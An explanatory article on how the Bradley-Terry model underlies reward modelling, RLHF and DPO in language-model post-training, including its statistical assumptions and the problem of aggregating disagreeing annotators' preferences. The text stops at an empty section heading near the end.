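# The Bradley-Terry Model in Language Model Post-Training and the Problem of Aggregating Preferences

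## How language models are trained on human comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things. Each thing has a single score, and the probability that a judge picks one over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Companies that build language models use it to turn judgments of the form "this response is better than that one" into a score for every response, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

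This causes few problems when the judges agree on what makes a good response. They often disagree, and only partly because of carelessness. One person may want warmth and another brevity, and their moral and political views may differ. A single score still has to rank the responses, so the method that produces it also determines whose judgment counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats fitting such scores as a form of preference aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one collective preference. This is a long-standing problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions.

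### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers train the network in several stages, which differ mainly in the signal used to measure how well it did.

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token in ordinary text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model continues documents very well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George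 W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained at the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate good responses. It is still trained to predict the next token, but the data are prompts paired with responses, and only the response tokens count towards the error, so the network learns to answer questions rather than predict them. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples in 2022. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

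The next stage, preference tuning, uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The model now learns from whole responses, and a comparison, unlike an example to imitate, also provides information about what to avoid. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, to give higher scores to the responses annotators preferred. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

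Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in the autumn of 2024 for the last stage of training Tülu 3, a small run on about 10,000 prompts that followed preference tuning on about a million pairs. DeepSeek then made the method famous by using it to develop most of R1's reasoning ability.

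Developers sometimes reorder or repeat these stages. According to Lambert, DeepSeek began training its reasoning model R1 on more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning, then applied verifiable rewards until the gains levelled off. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples. Preferences played a fairly small part late in the process, when a final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

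### Why developers ask for comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a helpful response. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge: people easily make the trade-offs involved but cannot spell them out, and they recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can specify it. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one also takes much less work than writing a good one. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints both results. Most readers will have a favourite, but it is hard to say what rule would pick the better poem.

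That argument supports judging responses instead of writing rules, but annotators could do this by rating each response from one to five rather than comparing responses. The usual worry about ratings is that they have no fixed meaning. One annotator may give a three where another gives a four, and the same annotator may grow stricter during an afternoon. Two decent responses may also both get a four, which doesn't show which is better. In a comparison, the annotator only has to put the responses in order. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings they collect as additional information, but he doesn't claim that anyone has shown this to be the best approach.

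Some evidence comes from a related case in which language models do the judging. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had one commercial model write grading criteria and another apply them. The pair averaged 71.3 per cent across a set of reward-model benchmarks when the second model compared two responses side by side, but 42.1 per cent when it marked each response separately. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because two responses that satisfy the same criteria get the same mark. But avoiding such ties is one of the reasons to ask for comparisons. These figures don't establish whether human annotators show a gap of that size.

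Lambert gives an example comparison of two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Response A bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should go through the slides a few times, get some sleep, and stop overthinking. Response B acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests doing one quick practice run, choosing the one or two points the audience should remember, and then resting.

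Suppose an annotator working for Anthropic in 2022 sees this pair of responses below the conversation so far. The annotator compares them on an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint for a tie. The annotator can also write notes and rate the conversation overall. Before training the reward model, the developers reduce the eight points to two outcomes, A won or B won.

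After that last step, an annotator who found B very slightly better and one who found A insulting contribute the same record. Lambert says other developers have made the same reduction.

The record also doesn't show whose preference it was. The "human preferences" are the choices of annotators, who mostly work for data companies under long written instructions that the buyer of the data has approved. Lambert lists two questions as open, whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own values when they choose, and whether preferences collected at work carry over to the people who eventually use the model.

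### A short history

The method began with Christiano and colleagues (2017), who showed people short clips of an agent playing Atari games, asked which clip was better, fitted a reward predictor to the answers and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in a paper that, according to Lambert, established much of the vocabulary still in use. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarise text. InstructGPT (2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions. Its reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage of reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. At the end of that year, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

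DPO appeared in May 2023 and had little effect at first. It caught on some months later with open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, once their developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step). Developers could then tune open models on preferences without using reinforcement learning.

### How much rests on comparisons in 2026

The leading companies do not release their full post-training recipes, and there is no published figure for the share of post-training that depends on preferences, so the public record supports only a rough account. In early 2023, RLHF was nearly the whole subject of post-training. By September 2026, Lambert described it as one part of post-training, better established than verifiable rewards but no longer where most of the innovation happens.

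Several technical reports from 2026 describe a similar training process. Developers fine-tune a general model, turn copies of it into specialists through further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists' skills into one final model. In the merger, the final model writes responses and the training procedure moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists, a technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists and went through two distillation phases in a row. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before its merger. No one compares two responses during the merger, because the final model learns from the specialists' probabilities, but it presumably inherits whatever preferences shaped the specialists.

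The Bradley-Terry model underlies one stage of post-training, preference tuning. It contributes little to a language model's ability to solve equations or fix software. Preference tuning shapes how a language model speaks to a frightened user, how much it hedges and how long its answers are. The Bradley-Terry model remains the default for this stage. Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models uses it, and DPO's training objective also assumes it.

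Developers sometimes also train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs made of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Judges cannot reasonably disagree about these pairs, so the problem of aggregating preferences does not arise.

### AI judges and written criteria

Much preference data now comes from language models instead of people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. The first large, documented use of AI judges was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model received a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, and chose the response that better fitted the principle. The rest of RLHF, including the mathematics, stayed the same.

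Developers still use human comparisons. Nvidia combines human and AI preferences in several of its models, and Lambert reports that the industry regards human data as a serious competitive advantage, though the exact balance of human and AI data in the newest models is unknown. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI data. One well-documented bias is that language models tend to favour their own responses over those of other models.

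The low noise of an AI judge can hide disagreement among people. If a hundred annotators split sixty to forty, the data retain some evidence of the split, which is lost when one AI judge returns the same verdict a hundred times. Written principles do not remove this problem, because somebody chose them. Halpern and colleagues observe that writing a constitution already involves aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone must still use discretion when two principles conflict.

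A rubric applies the idea of written principles to a single prompt by listing criteria for grading responses to it. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten items, some of them hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and some looser principles (engaging language, no unnecessary detail).

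Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward of this sort without any human preference labels. GPT-5 writes weighted criteria from the prompt alone. A second model scores a response on each criterion, giving 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it fails, and the rubric score is the weighted average. The full reward also includes an overall score from the second model and, where the prompt contains a checkable requirement such as a word limit, the result of a small program that checks it. Weng and colleagues trained four language models with this reward on 13,000 prompts. The models' average scores on five benchmarks for writing, instruction following and open-ended questions rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

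That procedure doesn't use a Bradley-Terry model, but it still produces one score per response. GPT-5 generated the rubric's items and their weights, using a template that the researchers wrote. A user who would have weighted the items differently had no more say than under RLHF, and arguably less, since some RLHF annotator might have shared that user's taste. But anyone can read the rubric and object to it, which is a real advantage.

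Other systems learn their rubrics from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the preference in the data. The two models then label new responses for DPO, which uses a Bradley-Terry objective. Jiang and colleagues use a similar method but score each response separately.

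The criteria that a judge of this kind writes out may also differ from whatever decides its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that list criteria, compare the two responses on each one and then name a winner. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right winner raised the share of right winners from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria, measured against evaluations drawn from human feedback, fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. When the training also rewarded the individual verdicts, their accuracy rose to 65.8 per cent.

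The researchers started with about 109,000 preference pairs, used a large language model to evaluate each one, and kept only those where the model agreed with the recorded preference. This filtering is sensible for training a reliable judge, but it would also discard pairs where the annotator had a sincere, unusual preference.

### Two users and one score

Two people could send the earlier prompt about panicking over tomorrow's presentation, word for word, and prefer different responses without either being mistaken about anything. The first finds sympathy from a machine grating and wants to hear that the presentation is manageable and what to do about it, so the blunt response is clearly better for her. The second wants the warm response, and would read the blunt one as a brush-off and close the window.

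The reward model scores a response based on the prompt and the response itself. Unless something in the prompt distinguishes the two users, the model gives the blunt response the same score for both users, and does the same for the warm response. The same response therefore ranks higher for both users. More comparisons from more annotators would make the two scores more precise, but could not make the ranking differ between the users. This raises the questions of which response should rank higher and who made that decision when the annotators themselves were split.

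## The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. When a judge compares two items, each item's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. For items i and j with strengths p_i and p_j,

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A response with strength 3 therefore beats a response with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The items could also be wines, or chess players, in which case a game decides the winner instead of a judge.

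Work on language models mostly uses the logarithm of the strength, which is the score r. Since p_i = e^(r_i), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_i gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

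Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), statisticians usually fix this constant by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one chosen item's score to zero. Because the zero point is a convention, a score of 2.3 doesn't show that a response is good. If all four responses to a prompt are bad, the least bad one still gets the highest score.

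### A worked example

Suppose judges compare responses A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times, then compare B and C 100 times and choose B 75 times. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that i beats j are p_i / p_j, or e^(r_i − r_j), so the score gap r_i − r_j is the natural logarithm of the odds. Each gap here is ln 3, about 1.10.

A's lead over C must then be 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1. The model predicts that A will beat C in 90 of 100 comparisons, although nobody has compared them yet. Such predictions are the model's main attraction. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model replaces those 45 unknowns with nine score gaps.

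Now suppose judges do compare A with C, and choose A only 60 times. Chance is a poor explanation, because even after allowing for uncertainty in the two results of 75, the model predicts that they would choose A between about 82 and 95 times. More likely, no three scores describe how these judges choose. They may have compared A with B on one quality and B with C on another, or different kinds of judges may have made the different comparisons. We can't tell which from the model alone.

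### Fitting the scores

Software that fits the model will still return three scores for these data. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. If i beat j w_ij times, the log probability of all the results is, apart from a constant, the sum of w_ij × ln σ(r_i − r_j) over every i and j. The software adjusts the scores until this sum stops increasing.

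The slope of the sum with respect to r_i is the number of comparisons i won minus the number the model predicts i would win against the same opponents. At the maximum the slope is zero, so each item's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this condition the retrodictive criterion.

In the example, A has 75 + 60 = 135 wins, B has 25 + 75 = 100 and C has 25 + 40 = 65. The best-fitting scores are about 0.49, 0 and −0.49. They predict that A beats B 62 times, B beats C 62 times and A beats C 73 times. These predictions match all three win totals but are off by 13 for each pair.

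The fit can go wrong in this way because the scores depend only on how many comparisons each item won and which opponents it faced, not on which of them it beat. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a tournament in which five teams each play one another once. Team D beats only E, which finishes joint last, and E beats only A, which finishes joint first. The model gives D and E the same score, though a football fan might well give E more credit.

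The same property supports one of the more persuasive arguments for the model. Many sets of pairwise probabilities would reproduce the observed win totals. Among these, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so they add as little as possible to what the totals imply. The model is therefore a sensible default when only the totals are known. The argument is weaker when results for individual pairs are available and disagree with the model's predictions.

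No formula gives the fitted strengths directly, so software finds them by repeated adjustment. The oldest method starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each p_i with i's total wins divided by the sum of n_ij / (p_i + p_j) over i's opponents j, where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the version of the example where A beats C 90 times, the ratio of A's strength to B's should end at 3. It starts at 1 and moves to 1.65, 2.10 and 2.43 in the first three rounds.

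That method is slow, and a rearrangement of the same equations published in 2023 usually reaches the solution much sooner. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) explains that both methods belong to one family, and that theorists had little understanding of when the newer one is preferable. Fang and colleagues cite a partial answer, which is that the newer method reliably settles near the solution if it updates the strengths one after another, but may fail to settle if it updates them all at once and the items fall roughly into two groups, with most comparisons between the groups.

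Sometimes no finite set of scores fits the data best. If A wins every comparison, for example, raising its score always improves the fit. Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Language model data fall far short of this condition. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless responses, as having about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so each response appears in about one comparison. The professional basketball data in the same list have 72,600 games among 30 teams.

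One remedy is to penalize large scores, which keeps them finite whatever the results. Another is to score every response with the same network, as a reward model does, so that comparisons on one prompt also affect the scores on another.

When the Bradley-Terry model is true, it needs little data. Fang and colleagues review proofs that, if researchers choose the pairs at random, the fitted scores approach the true ones for every item as long as the number of opponents per item grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. At that rate, a million items need only twice as many opponents per item as a thousand. These proofs assume that the model is true, and most also assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the scores. If the model is wrong and predicts a rate of 73 percent where the judges' real rate is 60, more data will not correct the prediction.

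### Where the model came from

Ernst Zermelo, better known for set theory, published the model in 1929 to rate chess players. He called the strengths *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths, and fitted them with the slow method described above. Chess still uses a closely related system, the Elo rating. Fang and colleagues note that an Elo update after a game amounts to one small step towards the maximum-likelihood scores.

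Two years before Zermelo, Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, developed a similar model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. He started from the observation that a person shown the same two samples on different days may choose differently, and does so more often when the samples are closer in quality. The rate at which the person's choices vary can therefore be used to measure how far apart the samples are.

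According to Hamilton and colleagues, little happened for most of the next quarter of a century. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it was named after them. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley highlights its early uses in food technology, marketing research and sport. In a taste test, as in a comparison of language model responses, the results come from a judge's opinion rather than a contest between the items.

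In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce gave the model a different foundation. Under his choice axiom, if some items are removed from a list, a person's chances of picking each remaining item are all multiplied by the same factor, so that they again add up to one. Suppose someone picks i from the full list with probability 0.3 and j with probability 0.1. Offered only i and j, that person should pick i with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the probabilities from the full list as strengths.

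### Scores as noisy values

In Thurstone's account of inconsistent observers, a judge perceives item i's value as X_i = r_i + ε_i, the item's score plus a random error, and picks the item with the higher perceived value. Economists call this a random utility model. It also leads to the Bradley-Terry model if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)).

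Shifting that curve by the score gives the probability that X_i is at most x. It equals exp(−p_i e^(−x)), because e^(r_i) = p_i. The corresponding density is p_i e^(−x) exp(−p_i e^(−x)). Item i wins at a perceived value of x if X_j falls below x, which has probability exp(−p_j e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all x gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ p_i e^(−x) exp(−(p_i + p_j) e^(−x)) dx.

With u = e^(−x), this becomes the integral of p_i e^(−(p_i + p_j)u) for u from zero to infinity, which equals p_i / (p_i + p_j).

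Thurstone used normally distributed errors. In the worked example, his model predicts 91 for A against C from the two results of 75, while Bradley-Terry predicts 90. No realistic experiment could distinguish these predictions. The models differ substantially only when win rates are extreme. If A beats B 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 99 per cent of the time, C should beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone's model.

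Simplicity is a defensible reason to choose the Bradley-Terry model over Thurstone's. Both models have a theoretical justification. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, the errors are normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, the errors are usually Gumbel, which gives Bradley-Terry. But nobody can inspect the stimuli to see which is right. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that the choice rarely matters in applications, and Hamilton and colleagues agree that the fitted models are usually very similar.

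The derivation also shows that scores are measured relative to the size of the judge's errors. A gap of 1.10 means that these errors reverse the choice one time in four. Suppose two people value A above B by the same amount v, but one chooses more consistently. Each picks A with probability σ(ηv), where η is the person's choice sharpness and is larger for the more consistent person. Comparisons determine only the product ηv, so a large score gap may come from a strong preference or from a mild one applied very consistently.

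### Assumptions about items and choices

The Bradley-Terry model first assumes that all the items lie on one scale. Thurstone insisted that an experimenter first specify the attribute to judge, such as weight or excellence of handwriting. Annotators often have to say which response is "better", which leaves the attribute open. If A and B differ mainly in accuracy while B and C differ mainly in tone, the first gap measures accuracy and the second measures tone, so adding them to predict A against C makes little sense. This alone could produce the 60 in the worked example, even with a single judge.

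Luce's axiom adds that the odds of choosing one option over another must not depend on which other options are available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and is then also offered a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so if the commuter is indifferent to colour, each option gets a third and the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

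This can matter even for data made of pairs, because some datasets contain rankings of several responses that developers then break into pairs. Fang and colleagues point out that these pairs may depend on one another, although the fitting procedure treats them as separate judgments. A ranking that includes two near-identical warm responses and one blunt one has the same structure as the bus problem.

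The model also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs, a property called stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the strong version requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies both versions. If A beats C 60 percent of the time, and the higher of the other two rates is 75 percent, the preferences satisfy the weak version but not the strong one.

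Rock-paper-scissors fails even the weak test. Each item always beats one of the others and always loses to the third, so if every pair plays equally often, all three have the same number of wins. The model therefore gives them equal scores and predicts even odds for pairs whose result is certain. Groups of voters can produce such cycles even when each voter has a consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues mention statistical tests for strong transitivity, as well as more flexible models that estimate the table of pairwise probabilities without requiring it to come from scores. Those models need more data and don't guarantee a ranking.

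The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the noise is the same for every pair, so two pairs with the same score gap must have the same win rate. Thurstone's original law did not require this. It divides the gap between two items by √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two items' errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors. With a gap of 1, the better item wins 76 per cent of the time if both standard deviations are 1 and the errors are independent. If one item is a risky joke with a standard deviation of 3, and nothing else changes, the win rate falls to 62 per cent. A Bradley-Terry fit would treat this as a smaller difference in quality, even though the gap is still 1.

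Correlation between errors has the opposite effect. Suppose A is a blunt response, B is a warm one, and B′ is B with one spelling mistake corrected. Judges may divide evenly between A and B, and almost evenly between A and B′, since the typo matters little compared with the difference in tone. The model then gives B and B′ almost the same score and predicts that judges will divide almost evenly between them. In fact, almost everyone would pick B′. A judge's opinion of warm responses applies equally to B and B′, so the errors cancel and the judge chooses based on the typo.

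Thurstone set the correlation to zero and the spreads equal in the simplest case of his law. He considered that version suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same two simplifications.

The basic model also has no place for ties. A judge who sees no difference must still pick a winner, as on the eight-point scale without a midpoint described earlier. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers commonly discard such pairs. Meta's team, for instance, trained Llama 3 on pairs with a clearly better response and discarded pairs whose responses were similar. This wastes judgments that somebody paid for and loses information, because a tie suggests that the two scores are close.

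Two extensions of the model allow ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two items falls below a threshold. The probability that i wins is then p_i / (p_i + νp_j), where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. With ν = 3, two equal items tie half the time, while an item three times as strong as its opponent wins 50 per cent of the time, ties 40 per cent and loses 10 per cent. Davidson (1970) instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to √(p_i p_j), which preserves Luce's rule for the odds of winning.

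Chen, Yang and colleagues built both extensions into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO but not with the extended versions. The ties came from automatic measures of similar quality rather than human judgments, so the experiment did not test how well the extensions handle people who can't decide.

### Interchangeable judges

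The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability that A beats B is the same whoever makes the comparison. Its formula has no term for the judge, so under the model, judges comparing the same pair disagree only by chance. Most of the dispute about aggregating preferences in language-model training concerns this assumption.

In 1927, Thurstone derived his law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges the same pair many times. He treated a group of observers who each judge the pair once as a separate case that needed an extra assumption. He thought extending the law to a group was probably safe for judgments of lifted weights. He was less sure about handwriting, but accepted the extension provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a sample.

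A split of 75 choices out of 100 for A can come from one hesitant judge or from a hundred decided ones, 75 of whom would always pick A. The hesitant judge has a mild or uncertain preference for A. In the decided group, ranking A higher gives 25 people the response they like less. The model gives the same gap of 1.10 in both cases because the counts are the same.

Such a split sometimes makes the Bradley-Terry model fit badly, but not always. The table shows two imaginary groups of 1,000 judges. Each judge always follows a fixed ranking of the three responses.

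| Ranking, best to worst | Judges in the first group | Judges in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 519 | 600 |
| A, C, B | 173 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 208 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 23 | 150 |
| C, A, B | 58 | 150 |
| C, B, A | 19 | 100 |

In both groups, 750 judges prefer A to B and 750 prefer B to C. In the first group, 900 prefer A to C, and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly even though the judges hold six different rankings and none of them chooses at random. In the second group, 600 prefer A to C. This is the awkward result from the worked example, produced here without any random choices, but the poor fit would at least warn a developer that something is wrong.

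The random-utility derivation explains why. It requires the random terms in the utilities to follow a Gumbel distribution, but those terms can represent lasting differences between people just as well as errors in judgment. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the judges agree, and one comparison from each judge is not enough to tell whether a 75 to 25 result reflects hesitation within each judge or disagreement between them.

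Statisticians have extended the model to cover different kinds of judge. A mixture model assumes several groups, each with its own scores, and averages the probability of A beating B over the groups, weighted by their size. Fang and colleagues call these models practically appealing but notoriously hard to analyse. In some cases two different sets of groups imply exactly the same pairwise probabilities, so no number of anonymous comparisons could distinguish them. According to a 2022 result, however, the probabilities determine the groups, except in special cases, when there are two groups, at least five items and comparisons of every pair.

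Other extensions add information about the judge to each comparison, so someone must have recorded that information. Fang and colleagues leave these models out of their main discussion because much of the statistical theory for them is still missing.

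## How RLHF and DPO use the model

Language model developers need scores for responses that nobody has compared, so they can't fit a separate score for each response. RLHF uses a reward model to compute the score from the response's text, while DPO computes it from the language model's own probabilities.

### The reward model

For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the reward model's training loss is

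−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The σ term is the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. Minimising the average loss is therefore the maximum-likelihood fit described earlier, except that it fits a network instead of a list of scores. The loss on a single comparison is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

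The network is usually a language model with a different output. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the one for InstructGPT by removing the final layer of a fine-tuned language model, which produces the token probabilities, and training the result to output a single number. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller model saved computing power and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

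Their labellers ranked responses instead of comparing two at a time. Each labeller saw between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, matching the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four, and Lambert adds that prompts with more responses would dominate the loss.

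The network does not take the labeller's identity as an input, so everyone's rankings shape the same scores. Because averaging gives each ranking equal weight, a labeller who ranks twice as many prompts has roughly twice the influence on those scores.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such a shared score carries over to other labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices in the group left out, slightly below the 72.4 per cent for the labellers whose choices they were trained on. But all of these labellers had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about users who want something else. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific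 group of people", mostly the labellers and themselves.

### Score against distance

RLHF then trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses that the policy π writes. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy π_ref and grows as the policy moves away. The reference is normally the fine-tuned model that training started from.

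*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

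Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

with the sum running over all possible responses. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), it can move inside the fraction:

Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The new denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let π*(y) be the denominator divided by Z. Substituting Zπ*(y) for the denominator gives

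KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z.

The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at π = π*. With the prompt restored,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β). It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

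Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and A's score is higher by 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is 7.4 and the policy writes A 65 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the factor is 2.7 and the policy writes A only 40 per cent of the time, so B remains more common despite its lower score. A very small β makes even a slight lead in score decisive, which matters for people with minority preferences.

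Developers can't apply this formula directly to a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of just 20 tokens. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, traditionally an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the token probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. Training therefore involves four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

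### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this machinery by using the formula in reverse. A reward function determines an optimal policy, so a policy can also stand for the reward function that would make it optimal. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This still contains the incomputable Z(x), but that term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two responses' scores, and both responses answer the same prompt. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels the term:

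P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

The last step replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. The result is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities that the policy and reference networks assign to two responses already in the dataset.

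Scores of this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, exactly one of the reward functions that differ only by these constants has the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary zero point of the scores separately for each prompt.

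DPO doesn't use the annotator's identity either. Liu and colleagues observe that the conventional method assumes that all annotators have the same preferences, which often skews the trained model towards the majority's preferences.

### One update

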